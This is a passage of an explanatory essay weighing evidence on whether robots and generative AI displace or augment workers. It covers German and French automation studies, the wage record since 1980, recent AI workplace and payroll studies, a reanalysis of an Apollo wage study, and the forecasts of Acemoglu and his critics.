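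Germany fits this fairly well. *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) found that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs made up for all of them. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that people who already worked in manufacturing had more stable employment because their plants moved them to new tasks. Most of the burden fell on young people entering the labor market, who had fewer factory jobs open to them.

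The German result is good news about the number of jobs, but it doesn't show whether the new service jobs pay as well as the factory jobs they replaced. It also comes from comparing regions, which identifies relative effects, as Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Adjusting to Robots*. To estimate national effects, they too need a model, and they use one of Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

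### Why firms that automate often hire

Studies of individual firms produce the most favorable results. Restrepo (2023) reviews them in *Automation* and reports that firms that automate tend to increase sales and employment relative to their competitors, while the share of their income that goes to workers falls.

Employment can rise at firms that automate while falling overall. Imagine two furniture factories with 100 workers each. One automates, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other. It grows to 110 workers, while its rival shrinks to 70. Someone comparing the two would credit automation with 40 extra jobs, but total employment has fallen by 20. Something similar happened in French manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite their own work with Claire Lelarge, which found that automating firms expanded at the expense of competitors, and that labor demand fell at those competitors.

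Restrepo also argues that if two firms pay the same wages and one has higher sales per worker, that firm is using more capital or more skilled people. The difference in sales doesn't show that the firm is more efficient overall or give it a reason to pay more than the going rate. This bears on Andreessen's claim that people in businesses full of technology are more productive and therefore earn more.

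### Has every major technology raised wages?

Andreessen argues from the premise that every major technology has led to more jobs at higher wages. The record mostly supports him on jobs. Labor demand grew while farming was being mechanized, and robots did not significantly reduce total employment in Germany or across the 17 countries. The main exception is the American robot study, and its estimate of the national effect is small.

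On wages, the premise fits the four decades after 1947 well, when total pay per person kept up with output per person. It fits the period after 1980 much less well. Average real wages in the United States rose by 29 percent between 1980 and 2016, but about two-thirds of that came from the workforce becoming better educated. For people with the same education as before, wages rose by roughly 10 percent.

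In the 2022 study, real wages fell for 121 of the 500 groups. Those 121 groups had made up 53 percent of the population in 1980, and men without a high-school degree saw their real wages fall by about 15 percent. The groups are defined partly by age, so these figures compare people in 2016 with similar people of the same age in 1980. A particular worker's pay may still have risen with experience, but someone who left school early and started work in 2016 could expect to earn less than a similar person had in 1980.

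Andreessen's observation that jobs and wages worldwide were at record highs in late 2019 can also be true, but his premise requires the stronger claim that technology reliably raises pay for the people whose work it changes. For 36 years, most of a working life, it did not do so for less educated Americans.

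## Is AI displacing or augmenting workers?

The studies of robots and software cover the years before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI that writes text and code began to spread through offices. Economists have since found large productivity gains in particular tasks, but little evidence of any effect on pay.

### Faster work and pay

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was one of the first large workplace studies. A software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Across about 5,000 agents, the assistant raised problems resolved per hour by roughly 15 percent. The least experienced agents gained about twice as much, and the best ones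 gained little.

This is augmentation, since the agents kept their tasks and got better at them, but that doesn't determine their pay. If each agent resolves 15 percent more problems and customers have as many problems as before, 87 agents can do the work of 100. All 100 keep their jobs only if the company finds 15 percent more support work, and customers rarely contact support just because the agents are faster.

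The assistant had learned from the chats of the company's best agents and passed their methods on to beginners. That made beginners more valuable but gave the company less reason to pay extra for experience. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) described a similar pattern across the wider research, with large gains in single tasks, especially for less experienced workers, that don't automatically lead to higher firm productivity or wages.

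Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of earnings and hours. The first version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, and only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached their pay. At those rates, someone who became 3 percent more productive would earn at most 0.2 percent more. The records end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, and Danish pay may react slowly because unions negotiate much of it.

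### Fewer jobs for young people

The most discussed evidence of displacement is payroll data from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The most exposed occupations are those where AI could do or speed up much of the work.

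*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the newest figure, a gap of 19 percent as of June 2026. This is not comparable with the 16 percent, because by the newer measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the 19 percent comes from employment growth in the less exposed occupations. Young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others, so it ended about 19 percent lower in relative terms (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

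Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI complements workers, especially for experienced ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing the codified knowledge people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have, and much worse at reproducing what people learn through years of practice.

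Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI came into wide use, and the gaps are larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. A Brookings literature review describes research in which job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. But higher rates can't easily explain the whole gap, because it kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or control for exposure to interest rates.

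Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, however, found in *Labor, Despite AI* that exposed workers gained on average relative to unexposed ones, particularly where firms developed their own AI instead of buying it. Equitable Growth notes that studies based on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, partly because they calculate the scores differently and partly because some follow firms while others follow workers.

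The ADP data show little change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. People can lose income even when average pay in an occupation is stable. For example, a graduate who would have become a programmer but takes a job in a café earns less, and the average pay of programmers stays the same.

### Is AI holding back American wages?

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. In April 2026 it reported that the picture "largely reflects stability" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but job losses in a small group may barely show in national figures. If an occupation group with 4 percent of all workers lost 5 percent of its jobs, total employment would fall by only 0.2 percent.

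Pay looks worse than employment. Real wages in the United States fell by 0.4 percent in the year to June 2026, and the labor share in the nonfarm business sector dropped to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Neither figure proves that AI is responsible. The labor share had been falling for decades, wage growth was returning to normal after the pandemic, and high-paying technology firms were cutting staff while restaurants and hospitals hired.

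The September 2026 headlines about AI holding back wages came from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study the investment firm Apollo published in July. Edlich and Slok measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that people were actually doing with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. They matched these scores to official wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. The share was at least half in 11 occupations, including programmers, data entry keyers and customer service representatives. Edlich and Slok report that after 2023 real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in high-exposure occupations than in the rest, but they detected no effect on employment. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay.

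The 6.7 percent figure is probably the predicted gap between an occupation where nobody uses AI and one where people use it for every task, rather than the gap between the 11 high-exposure occupations and the others. The study also gives an estimate for blue-collar occupations, but none of the 11 is blue-collar, so comparing high and low exposure could not have produced that estimate. Most likely, the main calculation used each occupation's exact score. The 11 occupations score about 0.47 higher than the others on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), which implies a gap of roughly 3 percent between the two groups.

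Edlich and Slok's own checks support the same conclusion. When they set the cutoff for high exposure at 0.4, the gap is 1.9 percent. At 0.6, it is 1.7 percent and not statistically significant. If AI were causing the gap, the stricter cutoff should have produced a larger gap. In the raw data for 2022 to 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9 percent in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4 percent across all 321.

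Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that the sample was too small to support a convincing conclusion, 凤凰网科技 reports. He also raised the problem that affects comparisons of towns with and without robots. If AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers, whose pay then rises. The gap between their pay and programmers' pay widens even if programmers have lost nothing. Acemoglu, whose work such a result would support, said there was still no convincing evidence that AI had significantly changed the wages of any industry or group. He expects the effect in the United States to appear eventually more in wages than in employment, because workers there change jobs easily and have a weak safety net.

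### Call centers

In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as an example of so-so technology, which displaces workers but saves little. Call centers have since adopted much better AI than the systems the two economists had in mind.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and Neil Thompson compared two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed over the past 40 years. The number of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent, but their wages rose by 39 percent. The number of inventory clerks grew by 175 percent, and their wages fell by 13 percent. Both occupations were, in a loose sense, equally "exposed" to computers. The effect on jobs and wages depended on whether computers took over the routine part of the work, leaving tasks that needed expertise, or the expert part, so that more people could do the job.

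Call centers use AI in both ways. A chatbot that resets passwords leaves the harder calls to people, so there may be fewer agents at higher pay, as happened with accounting clerks. An assistant that suggests replies to beginners makes the job easier to enter, as happened with inventory clerks. The American figures so far look more like the first case. In Edlich and Slok's data, the number of customer service representatives fell by 5.3 percent between 2022 and 2024, while their average real pay rose by 2.6 percent. But pay rose by 3.1 percent for cashiers, who hardly use AI at work, so AI may have had nothing to do with the agents' raise. Average pay also rises if the lowest-paid agents leave.

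Whether customer service AI is still a so-so technology depends on how much money it saves, which employment and pay figures don't measure.

### What the forecasters disagree about

David George, a general partner at Andreessen's firm, sees the steady employment figures as support for the firm's old argument about the lump of labor fallacy. In his May 2026 essay, which Lichtenberg summarizes, he recalled that farm machines eliminated about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century, and that the workers found other jobs. About a million bookkeepers lost their jobs to spreadsheets, but the country gained 1.5 million financial analysts. George also cited an Atlanta Fed paper in which more than 90 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years.

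This is decent evidence about the number of jobs, but like Andreessen's 2023 essay, it shows little about what the jobs pay. A bookkeeper who lost her job in 1990 did not necessarily become an analyst. George also pointed to growth in entry-level jobs where AI augments workers. The August 2026 revision of the Stanford study supports him less well, since it finds flat or rising employment in those occupations mainly among experienced workers.

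The Wall Street Journal brought Autor, Gimbel and the economist Anton Korinek together in June 2026 to debate whether an AI jobs apocalypse was coming. According to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor said technology both automates work and complements it. He thinks AI could help restore middle-class jobs, but calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. Korinek has said that if companies succeed in building AI that can do whatever people can, labor "becomes optional for the economy". This is compatible with the stability in Gimbel's data, because those data describe the AI that firms have used so far, while Korinek is talking about a technology that would end the scarcity of labor on which wages depend.

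Acemoglu thinks the outcome depends on what companies choose to build. He set out his case in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), which appears in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He considers it wasteful to make human and artificial intelligence imitate each other, because they are good at different things. For example, a tool that predicts which students will struggle with a lesson would make a teacher better, while a program built to replace the teacher would probably do a worse job. He told Fortune (2026) that real complementarity means enabling workers to do things they could not do before. In his model's terms, that would create new tasks for people.

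He doubts that the market will produce enough of these tools by itself. In his view, large technology firms already make money from software and advertising, a few of them dominate the market, and their leaders are attached to the idea of superhuman machines and undervalue human skill. His remedies include taxing labor and capital at the same rate and paying for demonstration projects. Conversable Economist (2026) describes a related proposal, which Autor co-wrote, with examples for electricians' assistants and patent examiners.

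Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, sees a paradox in this program. Autor defines expertise as a capability that is valuable partly because it is scarce. AI that spreads expertise to more people makes it less scarce, so it can't easily also make that expertise more valuable. In the customer-support study, for example, the assistant gave beginners what had set the best agents apart. Gans's point doesn't show that spreading expertise is bad for workers in general. If AI lets an electrician's assistant do work that used to require a master electrician, the assistant can earn more, the customer pays less and the master electrician loses some of the wage premium. Anyone designing a "pro-worker" policy therefore has to decide which of these workers it should help.

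Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about how much anyone can plan. In an online debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu proposed confining AI to safe uses after a series of security incidents. Gans replied that this would stifle experimentation and leave it to a few, and that people can learn to manage AI's faults as they appear. They were arguing about safety, but Gans's objection also applies to jobs. Nobody knew that spreadsheets would create so many jobs for analysts, and a government choosing which AI tools to support would have the same difficulty predicting their effects on employment.

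### Will AI replace less than 5 percent of work?

Acemoglu made his best-known forecast in 2024 and repeated it in the July 2026 essay. He expects AI to replace no more than 5 percent of the work people do within ten years. The calculation has two steps. By the end of the 2020s, he reasoned, AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. Judging by how slowly earlier technologies spread, firms would actually automate about a quarter of that within the decade:

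20 percent × ¼ = 5 percent

He predicted that this would add about 1.5 percent to GDP over the ten years.

The 20 percent figure already looks too low. Lichtenberg describes an OpenAI test in which experts compared the work of AI models and professionals on tasks that are harder than simple office work and take a person seven hours on average. The experts preferred the AI's work 83 percent of the time. Acemoglu concedes that the models have improved much faster than he and many others expected.

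The figure of a quarter is harder to challenge. If an agent succeeds at half of its tasks, someone still has to check which ones. When Scale AI tested models on whole freelance projects, the best one matched human quality on only 2.5 percent of them as of March 2026. Acemoglu knows the problem from dictating to his computer, which he has done since he injured his arms in 1997. The software was already about 95 percent accurate then, and he thinks it has barely improved for consumers since 2000. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

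However, Acemoglu's comparison with electricity probably understates the speed of AI adoption. The first central power stations opened around 1881, and only about half of factories and homes had electricity by the 1920s. AI runs on computers that offices already own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT was released. Using AI for some tasks is very different from handing them over completely, but it removes one of the obstacles that delayed electricity.

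If AI can do 40 percent of work and firms automate a quarter of that, 10 percent of all work would be automated, double Acemoglu's forecast. If they automate half, the share would be 20 percent. Either would mean far more displacement than he expects, but not necessarily lower wages, because in his model the effect on wages depends on how much money automation saves.
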